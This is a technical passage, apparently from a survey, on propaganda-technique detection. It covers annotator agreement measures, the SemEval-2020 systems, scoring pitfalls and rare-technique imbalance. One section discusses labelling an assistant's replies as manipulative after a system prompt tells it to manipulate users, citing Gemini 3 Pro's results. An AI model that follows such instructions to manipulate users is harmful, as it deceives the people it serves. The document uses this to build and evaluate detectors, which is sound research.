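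Recognising outlets could raise the score further, because all ten of QProp's propagandistic outlets also appear in the 2019 corpus. Propaganda is much more common in this mix than in QProp, so the two headline scores are not comparable. Flagging every article would give an F1 of about 73 on this mix and about 20 on QProp.

The classifier agreed closely with human annotators on articles written by Llama 3.1, a language model whose output was in neither corpus. This suggests that it learned more than how to recognize corpora and outlets. But a developer can't use its score of 98 to predict how well it would do on a news site it has never seen.

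### Labelling an assistant's replies by their origin

A developer who needs examples of manipulative replies could take the same shortcut. They would give an assistant a system prompt (instructions the model receives before a conversation) telling it to manipulate users, collect its replies, and label all of them manipulative. They would then label replies from the same assistant with an ordinary prompt, or from a more trusted model, as honest.

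Labeling articles by their source could mislabel many of them. *When Agents Persuade* prompted language models to write both propaganda and neutral articles, then used a classifier to detect propaganda. It flagged 77% of the articles Llama 3.1 wrote from propaganda prompts and 14.4% of those it wrote from neutral ones. If the classifier was right, labels based on the prompt would have been wrong for nearly a quarter of the propaganda-prompted articles and a seventh of the neutral-prompted ones. For GPT-4o, the classifier flagged 99% and 0%, so nearly all the labels would have been right.

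Labels based on the instructions given to a writer may be less accurate for conversations than for articles written on request. When the Google DeepMind team told Gemini 3 Pro to use manipulative cues, about 70% of its replies contained none, so by that count most labels based on the prompt would have been wrong.

The classifier could also learn to recognise the prompt or the model. Replies written under one system prompt may share a topic, a typical length or a few recurring phrases. A detector that relied on these would flag harmless replies from the same source and miss manipulation from a model it had never seen.

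Developers can check for this by keeping entire models and system prompts out of the training set and testing on those. They can also repeat the shuffling experiment by giving each prompt a random label and seeing whether the score stays high. People would still have to judge each reply in the test set individually.

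## How far do trained annotators agree?

Experts trained to label persuasion techniques often mark different passages in the same text. In two large news projects, from 2019 and 2023, agreement between annotators working independently was only about 0.3, on scales where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Both teams then had their annotators discuss their differences and agree on the final ("gold") labels.

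### Two measures of agreement

The simplest measure is the percentage of sentences on which two annotators agree, but it makes agreement look better than it is. Suppose two people read 100 sentences and each marks 10 as loaded language, but only 5 of these are the same sentences. They agree on 90 sentences, but 85 of those are sentences neither marked, and each person marked only half of the sentences the other did.

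Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this by comparing the disagreement between annotators with the disagreement that chance would produce:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

In the example, the annotators disagree on 10 sentences out of 100, so the observed disagreement is 0.10. The expected disagreement is the probability that two judgements drawn at random from all 200 differ. Since 20 of the 200 are marks, this is about 0.181. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.10 / 0.181, or about 0.45, which is below the usually recommended minimum of 0.667.

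In this basic form, alpha needs a fixed list of items for everyone to label. Span annotation has no such list, because annotators decide where each span starts and ends, and spans can overlap. Researchers could treat every word as an item, but then a dispute about one 30-word span would count as much as 30 disputes about single words. For this reason, Ramponi, Daffara and Tonelli (2025), in *Fine-grained Fallacy Detection with Human Label Variation*, used a measure called gamma instead of alpha, as Da San Martino and colleagues had done for the 2019 news corpus.

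Gamma compares the spans directly. It pairs up the two annotators' spans in whatever way gives the lowest total cost. Two identical spans cost nothing, and a span without a partner costs 1. If the boundaries of a pair differ, the cost is:

((gap between the starts + gap between the ends) / sum of the two lengths)²

The total cost divided by the average number of spans per annotator is the "disorder". Gamma compares this with the average disorder of randomly generated annotations:

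γ = 1 − observed disorder / expected disorder

In the invented news item about Port Ellery, one annotator marks all three spans. Another marks "heartless betrayal of working people" instead of "heartless betrayal", marks the sentence about enemy ships exactly, and overlooks the appeal to patriots. The boundary difference counts as (18/54)², or 0.11, and the overlooked span counts as 1. Dividing the total of 1.11 by the average of 2.5 spans per annotator gives a disorder of 0.44. If random annotations had a disorder of 1, gamma would be 0.56.

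Missing a span counts here as nine times as much disagreement as ending one too late. Researchers can also add a penalty for pairs whose labels differ. Gamma and alpha measure disagreement differently, so a gamma of 0.34 does not mean the same level of agreement as an alpha of 0.34.

### The 2019 news corpus

In early experiments, Da San Martino and colleagues found that ordinary annotators were unlikely to call a text propaganda if they shared its views. Learning eighteen techniques also takes more time than casual online workers can be expected to spend. The researchers therefore hired six professionals from an annotation company, four to label the articles and two to oversee the final version.

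The annotators had definitions, examples and a flowchart of questions that first separated logical fallacies from appeals to emotion. Their instructions encouraged them to mark the smallest stretch of text that contained the technique and to ignore their own feelings about the message. In a trial with four annotators and six articles, agreement (gamma) was only 0.34 for spans alone and 0.31 for spans and labels together.

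The researchers responded with a two-stage procedure. Two teams each took about 220 articles. The two annotators on each team first labelled the same articles independently, then met with a consolidator to discuss every instance and agree on a final version. The work took 395 hours, or about 53 minutes per article.

| Comparison | Gamma, spans only | Gamma, spans and labels |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators 1 and 2, before discussion | 0.30 | 0.24 |
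| Annotators 3 and 4, before discussion | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Annotator 1 and the final version | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Annotator 2 and the final version | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Annotator 3 and the final version | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Annotator 4 and the final version | 0.42 | 0.39 |

The higher figures in the lower rows do not prove that the final labels are reliable, because each annotator is being compared with labels they helped to write. A stronger test would compare both teams' final labels for the same articles, but in this corpus the teams worked on different articles.

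To find out why the annotators disagreed, Da San Martino and colleagues looked at the 11,122 instances that only one annotator had spotted in the first stage. The final version kept 5,921 of them, or 53%. The share kept ranged from 70% for annotator 1 to 31% for annotator 4. Requiring the labels to match as well as the spans lowered gamma only slightly. The researchers concluded that the annotators had mostly missed instances and had seldom labeled the same passage differently.

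This is a fair reading of the instances that were kept, but the discussions also rejected 5,201 marks that only one annotator had made. According to the final version, the other annotator was right not to mark them. Annotators therefore disagreed about how much evidence a technique needs, as well as overlooking examples of it.

The counts also show that the corpus depends heavily on discussion between annotators. It contains 7,485 instances, so if each retained mark became one instance, about 79% were initially noticed by only one annotator. With one annotator per article, the researchers would have missed many of these and kept many marks that other annotators considered wrong.

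### The 2023 campaign

More training did not solve the problem. *Holistic Inter-Annotator Agreement and Corpus Coherence Estimation* (Stefanovitch and Piskorski, 2023) describes a project in which about 40 people used the list of 23 techniques to label about 1,600 articles in English, French, German, Italian, Polish and Russian. Most were media analysts or language researchers, and around 80% had annotated similar texts before. They read 60 pages of guidelines, took a multiple-choice course and practised on sample articles. At least two people labelled each article, and every week the organisers sent each pair a report on where their labels conflicted.

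Alpha was 0.342 before the annotators discussed their labels. The organisers also split the annotators into two groups by how closely their work matched the final labels. Alpha was 0.415 in the better group and 0.250 in the weaker one, so even the better group was well below 0.667.

Experienced annotators called curators then led discussions of each article, and a second round of curation compared similar passages across the corpus. Two curators had earlier labelled the same articles independently and reached an alpha of 0.588. Stefanovitch and Piskorski use this figure as a rough estimate of the quality of the final labels, since they expect curators to be at least as consistent when curating. But the figure comes from one pair, and Piskorski and colleagues report that both worked on Italian, the only language with two curators, so the other languages have no such check.

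### Where annotators disagree

Stefanovitch and Piskorski also measured disagreement for each technique. They took cases where two annotators had marked nearly the same text and at least one had used a given label, then counted how often the other had chosen a different label. The table shows some of the results, with separate figures for the half of the annotators who agreed most with their colleagues.

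| Technique | Disagreement, all annotators | Disagreement, better half |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| Name calling | 8.1% | 9.6% |
| Appeal to fear or prejudice | 9.1% | 9.5% |
| Exaggeration or minimisation | 20.8% | 17.6% |
| Flag-waving | 28.6% | 66.7% |
| False dilemma | 40.0% | 15.4% |
| Doubt | 42.6% | 28.6% |
| Repetition | 44.4% | 66.7% |
| Red herring | 50.0% | 60.0% |
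| Whataboutism | 50.0% | 50.0% |

These figures leave out every instance that one annotator missed. The 4.2% for loaded language means that annotators who marked the same phrase nearly always gave it the same label, but they may still have disagreed often about which phrases were loaded enough to mark.

The better half of the annotators disagreed much less about false dilemma than the whole group did, so more training would probably help. They disagreed more than the whole group about repetition, which Stefanovitch and Piskorski attribute to a definition that combines two different kinds of repetition. Small samples may also be a factor, since many of the high figures are simple fractions such as one half or two thirds, as one would expect from a handful of cases.

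A technique can also be easy to label in one project and hard in another. When Ramponi and colleagues had two experts mark twenty fallacies in Italian posts, doubt had the highest agreement, with a gamma of 0.71 for classification. This is probably because the Italian list leaves out "questioning the reputation", a technique on the 2023 list that annotators often confused with doubt. Loaded language had lower agreement on the Italian list, at 0.44, perhaps because that list also has a broad label for appeals to emotion. So adding a technique to a list can make similar techniques harder to label, even if their definitions stay the same.

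Annotators of the Italian posts agreed least on cherry picking, at 0.34. Cherry picking is close to card stacking, so the low agreement supports the decision to leave card stacking out of the 2019 list.

Annotators seem to agree more on narrower tasks. Helwe, Calamai and colleagues (2023), in *MAFALDA*, cite an earlier project whose annotators looked only for personal attacks and reached 0.79 on Cohen's kappa, another measure that corrects for chance. But annotators who look for one fallacy miss others. When Helwe and colleagues relabelled texts from a project that had checked each one for a single fallacy, they found other fallacies in some of the texts marked as clean.

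### Mistakes and differences of opinion

Stefanovitch and Piskorski concluded from their meetings with annotators that most disagreement in the 2023 campaign came from people not following the guidelines. Some took the names of techniques too literally. The simplification family covers patterns of reasoning, such as assuming one cause where there are several, but these annotators marked passages that seemed too simple or that played down certain facts, which the guidelines would call minimisation.

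Some annotators let their own views decide whether a person counted as an authority or an idea counted as a value. Media analysts used their professional knowledge of the subject, although the guidelines forbade this, or treated the task as fact-checking. For loaded language and name calling, cultural differences affected which words annotators found emotional or insulting.

Clearer instructions could correct the literal readings. Using background knowledge is less clearly a mistake, since some techniques, such as straw man, are hard to recognise without it. Helwe and colleagues give the example "Use disinfectants or you will get Covid-19!" One reader may take this as a plausible warning, while another who knows that the virus does not spread through contaminated surfaces may call it an appeal to fear. Helwe and colleagues count this difference as legitimate, but under the 2023 guidelines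 the second reader's use of outside knowledge would be an error.

The ban makes the task more uniform, but it also makes the labels less useful for finding out what people want to know about a text, such as whether a warning describes a real danger.

### Checking consistency across languages

Standard measures compare only people who have labelled the same articles. To compare annotators who had no articles or even languages in common, Stefanovitch and Piskorski devised Holistic IAA, where IAA stands for inter-annotator agreement. A program converts each marked span into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, using a model that gives similar numbers to similar sentences in different languages. It then finds pairs of spans that are similar enough and calculates:

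Holistic IAA = similar pairs with the same label / all similar pairs

In one pair, an annotator marked a German phrase meaning "religious-fanatical" as loaded language, and another marked the Polish for "religious fanatics" as name calling.

The second round of curation raised the score for the corpus from 0.567 to 0.574. Leaving out loaded language and name calling, which make up nearly half of the annotations, lowered these scores to 0.323 and 0.346. The formula does not correct for chance, so labels can raise the score just by being very common.

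The program also makes many false matches. The researchers checked 502 pairs with conflicting labels and found that 237 had unrelated meanings, so the scores probably underestimate the consistency of the final labels. But they designed Holistic IAA to compare annotators who did not share articles, and in that situation its ranking of annotators had a correlation of only 0.20 with the standard ranking, compared with 0.80 on shared articles. Both correlations are based on ten comparisons.

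Holistic IAA therefore looks more useful for finding labels to recheck than for measuring agreement. It also cannot detect instances that every annotator missed, since they have no spans to compare.

### Does human disagreement put a ceiling on accuracy?

Instances that annotators miss can make a good detector look bad. Suppose a set of articles contains 100 true instances, and the gold labels come from one annotator who marks 60 of them and nothing else. A perfect detector flags all 100, but only 60 of its flags match a gold label, so its precision is 0.60. It finds everything the annotator marked, so its recall is 1. Its F1 is 2 × 0.60 × 1 / 1.60, or 0.75. A worse detector that flagged only the annotator's 60 instances would have an F1 of 1.

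A program can score higher than annotators score against each other, although many researchers treat agreement between annotators as an upper limit. If another annotator in the same example also finds 60 of the 100 instances, and the two miss instances independently, they will have 36 in common, so scoring one against the other gives an F1 of 0.60. Together they will have found 84 instances. Scored against these combined labels, a perfect detector has a precision of 0.84, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.91.

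Real annotators also make false marks, and they tend to miss the same subtle examples. Simply combining the first-stage labels in the 2019 corpus would have kept thousands of marks that the annotators later rejected. Discussion can remove such errors. To the extent that it does, the final labels are better than any one person's, and agreement before discussion is only a loose guide to how high a detector can score.

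A program can agree with individual annotators more than they agree with each other. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, simulated two annotators who followed the same rule but applied it with some randomness. They trained a simple classifier on 1,000 examples, half labelled by each annotator. On new examples, the classifier's average F1 against the annotators was 0.67, while the annotators' average F1 against each other was 0.58. The classifier scored higher because it had learned the rule without the randomness.

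Agreement and classifier scores were still correlated, at 0.48. Low agreement therefore suggests that a classifier will score poorly, although it doesn't strictly limit the score. In further simulations, Richie and colleagues found that classifiers could score below human agreement when they lacked information that the annotators had used. Persuasion detectors often lack such information. An annotator who reads the whole article learns that Marsh is an opposition leader speaking at a rally, but a program given only Marsh's sentence about enemy ships lacks that information.

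In a related mathematical argument, *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) treats accuracy measured against combined human labels as a lower bound on a model's true accuracy. This is plausible if human errors are mostly random, but a detector can learn mistakes that its annotators share. If annotators regularly overlook flattering language and the detector learns to do the same, its misses will match their test labels and its score will be too high.

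Scoring the annotators themselves against the final labels is a more useful comparison. For the 2023 campaign, Stefanovitch and Piskorski did this by treating each annotator's original annotations as a classifier's output. The better group had an average micro F1 of 0.603 and the weaker group 0.284. A detector that scored 0.6 on the same measure would be about as close to the final labels as a good annotator working alone. The human scores are probably inflated, because these annotators took part in the discussions that produced the final labels.

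Helwe and colleagues avoided that problem by recruiting four people who had not helped make the gold labels. On 20 texts, they averaged an F1 of 0.749 for judging whether text was fallacious at all, but only 0.186 for naming the exact fallacy. When Helwe and colleagues used one participant's labels as the gold standard for the others, the best result was 0.144. This suggests that the jointly made gold labels were better than any one person's, although they were easier to match because they often allowed more than one answer.

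### Keeping the disagreement

Helwe and colleagues deliberately allow more than one correct label. They argue that forcing annotators to choose one penalises programs for giving equally good answers. For example, the claim that a candidate will win the next primary because they won the last one could be a false cause, if the earlier win has no effect on the later one, or a causal oversimplification, if it helps but is only one factor.

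Their gold labels therefore give each span a set of answers, any of which counts as correct. If the set includes "no fallacy", a program is not penalised for leaving the span unmarked. Under this method, either appeal to fear or consequential oversimplification could count as correct for the sentence about enemy ships in the Port Ellery item. If both techniques are definitely present, annotators can enter the span twice, and a detector must then find both. Labelling 200 texts and writing a justification for each label took 130 person-hours.

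Ramponi and colleagues had two experts label 1,440 posts in five rounds and kept their labels separate. After each round, the experts discussed their differences and corrected slips, but they kept both answers when the text supported two readings. The work took about 380 hours. Gamma for the final spans was 0.62, much higher than in the first stage of the 2019 project, but it was measured after the experts had corrected their errors.

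The experts' agreement after discussion, measured by gamma, stayed between 0.6 and 0.7 in every round. The researchers take this as evidence that discussion can remove only some of the disagreement, but they had also told the experts to keep genuine differences, which partly explains the result. Even so, after months of working with the same definitions, the two experts read many posts differently, mostly disagreeing about which stretches of text to mark.

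To score a detector, Ramponi and colleagues compare its output with each expert's labels separately and average the results. A detector that copies one expert therefore can't get a perfect score if the two disagree. The separate scores also show how much a detector's measured accuracy depends on which expert it is compared with. Counting either expert's label as correct would hide this, but it is fairer to a detector that can give only one label. Two experts are a small sample, as Ramponi and colleagues acknowledge, and their differences may not resemble those among ordinary users.

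Some of these differences are consistent enough to predict. In *CoCoLoFa* (2024), a collection of news comments containing logical fallacies, one expert regularly found more fallacies than the other. If two such experts labelled a test set for manipulation by an assistant, a cautious detector would seem to miss a lot under the first expert's labels but could look accurate under the second's. Developers would need to decide how strong a case should be before it is flagged, which more discussion between annotators cannot settle.

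The same project had asked people to write comments containing a particular fallacy, and annotators sometimes identified a different one. *CoCoLoFa* raises the question of whether the writer or the reader should decide which fallacy a text contains. This mismatch is another reason not to label an assistant's replies by the technique the prompt asked for.

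## How does a system find and name techniques in a news article?

The programs that set the benchmark for news articles first find the spans of text that use a technique, then name the technique in each one. In the SemEval-2020 competition, the best F1 score was about 52 for finding spans and about 64 for naming the techniques in correct spans that the organisers supplied.

### The multi-granularity network

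Da San Martino and colleagues published an early system along with their 2019 news corpus. Only about 24% of the sentences in their test set contained a technique, so a program that labels every word has many chances to raise a false alarm. Their multi-granularity network reduces these by judging the whole sentence as well as its words:

1. BERT encodes the sentence and each of its tokens.
2. One layer scores the sentence for whether it contains any technique.
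3. A small component called a gate turns that score into a single weight.
4. Another layer scores each token for every technique and for "none", and the network multiplies these scores by the weight.

If the weight is zero, the network marks nothing in the sentence, even if a single word looks suspicious. In the invented Port Ellery item, the sentence reporting the vote should get a weight near zero, and Marsh's sentence about enemy ships a much higher one. The gate also affects training, because the token layer learns nothing from a sentence with a weight of zero. It therefore learns mainly from sentences that might contain a technique.

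| Program | Precision, spans only | Recall, spans only | F1, spans only | F1, spans and names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 39.57 | 36.42 | 37.90 | 21.39 |
| BERT trained on sentences and tokens, no gate | 39.26 | 35.48 | 37.25 | 19.92 |
| Network with a hard gate | 43.29 | 34.74 | 38.28 | 21.82 |
| Network with a soft gate | 44.12 | 35.01 | 38.98 | 22.58 |

The gate raised precision by several points and lowered recall slightly. A hard gate can set the weight to exactly zero, while a soft gate only brings it close to zero. The soft gate did better, probably because the sentence scores were unreliable. Even the best sentence classifier in the paper had an F1 of only 60.98, so a hard gate discards some sentences that do contain a technique.

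The network's F1 score was only about one point higher than plain BERT's. The network's score fell from 38.98 to 22.58 when it had to name the technique in each span as well as find the span.

The team then put the network online in a public tool, *Prta* (Da San Martino, Shaar and colleagues, 2020), which collects articles from about 250 sources and highlights the techniques it detects. Users can also submit their own text and set a minimum confidence for highlighting. In an excerpt from a 1940 Winston Churchill speech, the tool found flag-waving and appeal to fear, which its developers considered understandable in a speech meant to prepare the British for war.

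Prta also charts the techniques each outlet uses. In coverage of gun control, it found more flag-waving and slogans at Fox News, and more labelling and doubt at the BBC. The network's precision was about 24% when judged on both the span and the technique's name, so many of the flags behind such a chart are likely to be wrong. The comparison is sound only if the errors are similar for both outlets.

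### From one task to two

In 2019 the same researchers also ran a competition on a slightly larger version of the corpus. Twelve teams tried to find and name techniques in a single task (Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and Nakov, 2019, *Findings of the NLP4IF-2019 Shared Task on Fine-Grained Propaganda Detection*). The winning team fine-tuned BERT to label each word and repeated examples of rare techniques in the training data. Its F1 was 24.88. In the easier task of deciding whether a sentence contained any technique, the best of 25 teams reached an F1 of 63.23.

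Because scores on the harder task were low, the organisers split it into finding spans and naming techniques for SemEval-2020, so that teams could concentrate on one step at a time. The new corpus had 536 articles with 8,981 labelled snippets. Teams trained their programs on 371 articles, tuned them on a development set of 75, and submitted final answers for a test set of 90. Of the 250 teams that registered, 44 submitted test results, 35 for finding spans and 31 for naming techniques. The organisers released the test material for finding spans first, because the material for naming techniques would have revealed the correct spans.

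### How the span score works

The span task gives partial credit, as the 2019 scoring did, but ignores the name of the technique. It first merges any overlapping flags, then calculates:

precision = sum of (overlap / length of the flag) / number of flags

recall = sum of (overlap / length of the gold span) / number of gold spans

Suppose annotators marked "stupid and petty" (16 characters) and the detector flagged only "petty" (5 characters). The flagged text is all inside the annotated span, so precision is 5/5, or 1. Recall is 5/16, or 0.31, and F1 is 0.48.

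Suppose the detector instead flags the whole 53-character clause "how stupid and petty things have become in Washington". Precision is 16/53, or 0.30, recall is 1, and F1 is 0.46. The two mistakes score almost the same, although a reader might find one highlighted word clearer than a whole clause. A span F1 of 50 can therefore come from a program that finds half the spans exactly, or from one that finds nearly all of them with poor boundaries.

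These formulas follow the 2019 definition. In their paper on the 2020 competition, Da San Martino and colleagues swap the two lengths, which must be a mistake. If a program flagged an entire article containing ten gold spans, the printed formula would give a precision of 10, when the maximum should be 1.

### Turning spans into tags

To find spans, a program needs to represent them as labels on individual words. Hitachi, the team that won the span task, used BIO tags. B marks the first word of a span, I marks each later word in it, and O marks any word outside a span. For "a heartless betrayal of working people" in the Port Ellery item, the correct tags are O B I O O O. The separate tag for the first word lets the program mark two adjacent spans without joining them.

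An encoder that picks the best tag for each word separately can produce impossible sequences, such as an I directly after an O. Chernyavskiy, Ilvovsky and Nakov (2021), in *Transformers*, found that about 3.5% of the predicted tags formed such sequences. A common remedy is a conditional random field, or CRF, a layer that scores whole sequences of tags:

score of a sequence = sum of the scores for each word's tag + sum of the scores for each pair of neighbouring tags

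The encoder supplies the word scores, and the CRF learns the pair scores from the training data. Suppose the encoder gives "heartless" 2.0 for O and 1.8 for B, and gives "betrayal" 2.2 for I and 1.0 for O. Choosing the best tag for each word gives O I, which is impossible. If the CRF has learned a score of −10 for an I after an O, and 0 for the other pairs, the totals are:

| Tags for "heartless betrayal" | Calculation | Total |
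|---|---|---|
| O I | 2.0 + 2.2 − 10 | −5.8 |
| O O | 2.0 + 1.0 | 3.0 |
| B I | 1.8 + 2.2 | 4.0 |

The CRF chooses B I and so marks the whole phrase.

Adding a conditional random field (CRF) gives a modest improvement. In *ApplicaAI at SemEval-2020 Task 11*, Jurkiewicz, Borchmann and colleagues (2020) trained the encoder RoBERTa ten times with a CRF and ten times without. The average F1 on the development set was 47.4 with the CRF and 45.2 without it.

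A CRF also leaves some mistakes uncorrected. In *aschern at SemEval-2020 Task 11* (2020), Chernyavskiy and colleagues, who came third in the span task, found that their models often included only one of a pair of quotation marks, so they added a rule that restores the missing one and trims stray punctuation. On the development set, RoBERTa alone scored 47.8. Adding a CRF raised the score to 48.8, combining the two models raised it to 49.6, and correcting punctuation raised it to 49.9.

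### Hitachi's system for finding spans

*Hitachi at SemEval-2020 Task 11* (Morio, Morishita and colleagues, 2020) describes the winning system. For each word, the system combines the output of a pre-trained language model with the word's part of speech and whether the word names a person, place or organisation. Another network then processes the sentence in both directions, and a CRF assigns the BIO tags.

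The researchers also trained the program on two auxiliary tasks, naming the technique for each word and predicting whether the sentence contained propaganda. They hoped the naming task would help the program find spans of rare techniques.

The system took the idea for its sentence task from the 2019 network and used a simpler form of that network's gate. Its word-level layers learned only from sentences that contained propaganda, and the finished program marked spans only in sentences whose score passed a threshold.

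The team repeated this design with six families of language model, including BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. It kept the three best settings for each family and trained five models with each setting on different parts of the data, for a total of 90 models. It then combined them into an ensemble, in which a simple classifier learned how much weight to give each model's output.

Combining six model families barely improved span detection. On the development set, the full ensemble had an F1 of 49.39, compared with 49.33 for an ensemble of RoBERTa models alone. Combining families helped more with naming techniques, where the full ensemble scored 64.63 and the best single family 63.41. A developer who only wants to find spans could probably get nearly the same result from RoBERTa models alone, with much less computation.

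### ApplicaAI's silver data

Jurkiewicz and colleagues, who came second in finding spans and first in naming techniques, created extra training data by machine. Researchers call such labels silver, to distinguish them from the gold labels that people produce. The method, known as self-training, has four steps:

1. Train RoBERTa with a CRF on the gold articles.
2. Use this model to mark spans in 500,000 sentences taken from the web.
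3. Train a new model on the gold and silver data together.
4. Repeat with the improved model and new sentences.

The team did three rounds and kept every silver label, including those the model was unsure of. A likely reason the model can learn from its own guesses, despite their mistakes, is that the new sentences contain many wordings that the 371 training articles lack.

In the team's later experiments, one round raised the average F1 for finding spans from 47.4 to 49.1, and three rounds raised it to 50.0. Scores varied a lot between training runs. With silver data, the CRF no longer made a measurable difference, so their gains seem to overlap.

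Silver data was less useful for naming techniques. It lowered the average score of every model the team tested, in one case from 72.4 to 71.3. One program found the spans for this data and another named them, so the labels contained the errors of both. Models trained on silver data still helped as members of an ensemble, perhaps because they made different mistakes from the other models.

The winning entry for naming techniques averaged the probabilities from three versions of RoBERTa. The first took the passage as input, with markers at the start and end of the snippet. The second also gave more weight to rare techniques during training. The third combined that weighting with silver data and a small network that processed only the words of the snippet.

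On the development set, the span system marked 23% of the gold spans fully and 43% partly, and missed 33%. It also tended to merge two spans separated by "and".

### Official and corrected scores

After the competition, the organisers found a bug in the scoring software. They published corrected results in an appendix and asked others to cite those, but the original figures still circulate.

| Team | Finding spans, official F1 | Finding spans, corrected F1 | Naming, official F1 | Naming, corrected F1 |
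|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitachi | 51.55 | 51.74 | 61.73 | 63.13 |
| ApplicaAI | 49.15 | 49.88 | 62.07 | 63.74 |
| aschern | 49.10 | 49.59 | 62.01 | 63.30 |

The correction did not change the order of these three teams in either task. Their naming scores are so close that the ranking has little meaning. ApplicaAI officially led aschern by one snippet out of 1,790.

### Why the naming score overstates the whole pipeline

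The naming scores look better than the span scores, but the programs were given the correct spans to name. On a new article, they would have to use the spans found in the first step, including any errors.

The gold spans also contain clues to the technique labels. The organisers' baseline used only the snippet's length and still had a corrected F1 of 25.20. The test file listed a snippet twice when it had two labels, so teams knew how many labels to give.

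One of the most successful tricks relied on the gold spans, the snippets that annotators had marked. Chernyavskiy and colleagues counted how often the same words appeared among an article's gold spans and labelled them as repetition if they appeared three times or more. This rule alone added 3.2 points on the development set, in a system that reached 67.07. It works because the annotators had marked both the original phrase and its repeats. If a detector missed one or two of them, the rule would have much less to count.

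The competition did not test the two steps together. If a program found spans as well as Hitachi's and named them as accurately as ApplicaAI's, its F1 for the full task would be roughly 0.517 × 0.637, or 0.33. This assumes that the spans it found were as easy to name as the rest. Common techniques may be easier to find and to name, which would raise the figure, while poorly placed span boundaries would lower it.

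Later papers sometimes fail to separate the scores for finding techniques and naming them. *When Agents Persuade* gives 0.62 as the best F1 for detecting techniques in this competition and attributes it to a RoBERTa model with a CRF. But ApplicaAI used the CRF to find spans, with an F1 of about 0.50, and scored 0.62 in the naming task. Creanga and colleagues also cite 0.62 as the competition's best result after describing both tasks. A reader could easily conclude that these programs find and name techniques in a raw article about twice as well as they probably do.

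### Combining systems

The organisers also tested what happens when several teams' span systems work together. They compared the flags character by character in three ways:

- Union, which marks a character if any system flagged it. This finds more of the gold spans but raises more false alarms.
- Intersection, which marks a character only if every system flagged it. This has the opposite effect.
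- Majority vote, which marks a character if more than half of the systems flagged it. The results fall between the other two.

Combining everything marked by any of the top two or three systems gave a higher F1 than Hitachi's system alone. Keeping only what the top two both marked raised precision from Hitachi's 56.54 to 66.95, but lost many of the spans. Developers can choose between fewer false alarms and fewer misses this way without training anything new. Even when the two best systems agreed, about a third of what they marked was wrong by this measure.

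For naming techniques, a majority vote among the top three systems raised the official F1 from 62.07 to 63.63. Adding more systems did not improve it further.

### Falls from the development set to the test set

During the first phase of the competition, teams could submit to the development set as often as they liked and see their scores. Some of the leaders then did much worse on the test set. In the span task, the team syrapropa fell from first place to 25th as its F1 dropped from 53.40 to 36.20, and PALI fell from second to 18th as its F1 dropped from 52.35 to 40.57. In the naming task, ApplicaAI kept first place, but its score dropped from 70.46 to 62.07.

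The organisers suspect overfitting, meaning that a program has adapted to details of its tuning data that do not hold elsewhere. Repeated attempts encourage this, because the highest-scoring version may be partly lucky. A similar drop occurred in 2019, when the leader in the sentence-level task scored 68.83 on the development set but 61.38 on the test set. Scores reported only for a development set, including many of those for individual components above, are therefore likely to be somewhat too high.

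The balance of errors also changed between the development and test sets. Hitachi's precision rose from 42 to 57, while its recall fell from 62 to 47. The other leading teams show the same reversal, so the cause is probably the data.

One plausible cause is the labelling. At least three additional experts reviewed the labels of the test articles, which contain about 20 labelled snippets each, compared with 14 in the development set. If the reviewers added techniques that the first annotators had overlooked, more of a program's flags would match a labelled snippet, but the program would also have more snippets to miss. The test articles may also simply contain more propaganda.

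### Fine-tuned encoders since 2020

Published results since the competition suggest slow progress on finding spans. In 2021, Chernyavskiy and colleagues reached an F1 of 48.87 on the development set with RoBERTa, a CRF and their punctuation rule, slightly below the aschern team's score with a similar system a year earlier.

Lei and Huang (2023), in *Discourse Structures Guided Fine-grained Propaganda Identification*, had more success by using the structure of the article. They noticed that in the development articles of the 2019 corpus, propaganda appeared in 43% of the sentences that a program had classified as opinion or evaluation, but in only 17% of those that gave the current background to the story.

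The detector learned to detect propaganda while also learning to reproduce the outputs of two trained "teacher" models. One teacher identifies how a sentence relates to its neighbours, for example by giving a cause or a contrast, and the other identifies the sentence's role in the news story. The detector used Longformer, an encoder that can process a whole article at once.

This raised F1 from 37.03 to 41.48 for individual tokens, and from 60.41 to 65.21 for sentences. Both versions used the same encoder and data, so the comparison is fair. Most of the improvement came from higher recall. The token score is not directly comparable with Hitachi's 51.74, because the test articles are different and Lei and Huang score tokens instead of giving partial credit for spans. Their detector does not name the techniques it finds.

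Other researchers have tried prompted language models on the SemEval-2020 data, and more recent work fine-tunes language models to find and name techniques together. In *ProBel* (2026), a model trained specifically for this task scored between 17 and 42 micro F1 on English and Arabic. *ProBel* uses a list of 23 techniques and different texts, so comparing its scores with the 22.58 from 2019 would not show how much the field has improved.

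## Why are common techniques found and rare ones missed?

The best system for naming techniques in SemEval-2020 had an overall F1 of about 64. Its F1 was 78 for loaded language, but only 8 for the class that combines bandwagon with reductio ad Hitlerum. One reason is that classifiers have few examples of rare techniques to learn from. Some techniques also depend on the structure of an argument or on facts outside the text, and people disagree about how to apply some of the labels.

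### How uneven the examples are

The 2019 news corpus of Da San Martino and colleagues contains 7,485 instances of propaganda techniques, of which 2,547 are loaded language and 1,294 are name calling. It has only 48 red herrings, 17 instances each of bandwagon and obfuscation, and 15 straw men. The six rarest techniques together make up about 3% of the instances.

Suppose a classifier correctly names every instance of loaded language and name calling and gets all the others wrong. Its accuracy is:

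(2,547 + 1,294) / 7,485 = 51%

The program never finds 16 of the 18 techniques, yet its accuracy is 51%. Its micro F1 is also 51, because micro F1 equals accuracy when a program gives each span exactly one label. Its macro F1 is at most 11 out of 100, because macro F1 is the average of the 18 techniques' separate scores, and 16 of those are zero.

Real systems can fail in a similar way. The team NoPropaganda came fourth in the corrected SemEval-2020 ranking for naming techniques, with an overall F1 of 60. It scored zero on both classes that the organisers had created by merging rare techniques.

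Newer corpora are also uneven. In the 2026 Slavic corpus of Piskorski and colleagues, loaded language has 1,110 instances and the rarest technique, false equivalence, has 74. That is a ratio of 15 to 1, compared with 170 to 1 between loaded language and straw man in the 2019 corpus. *When Agents Persuade* avoided the problem by training its detector on only the six most frequent techniques, which cover 75% of the instances in that corpus, so the detector cannot find the other twelve.

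### Scores by technique in SemEval-2020

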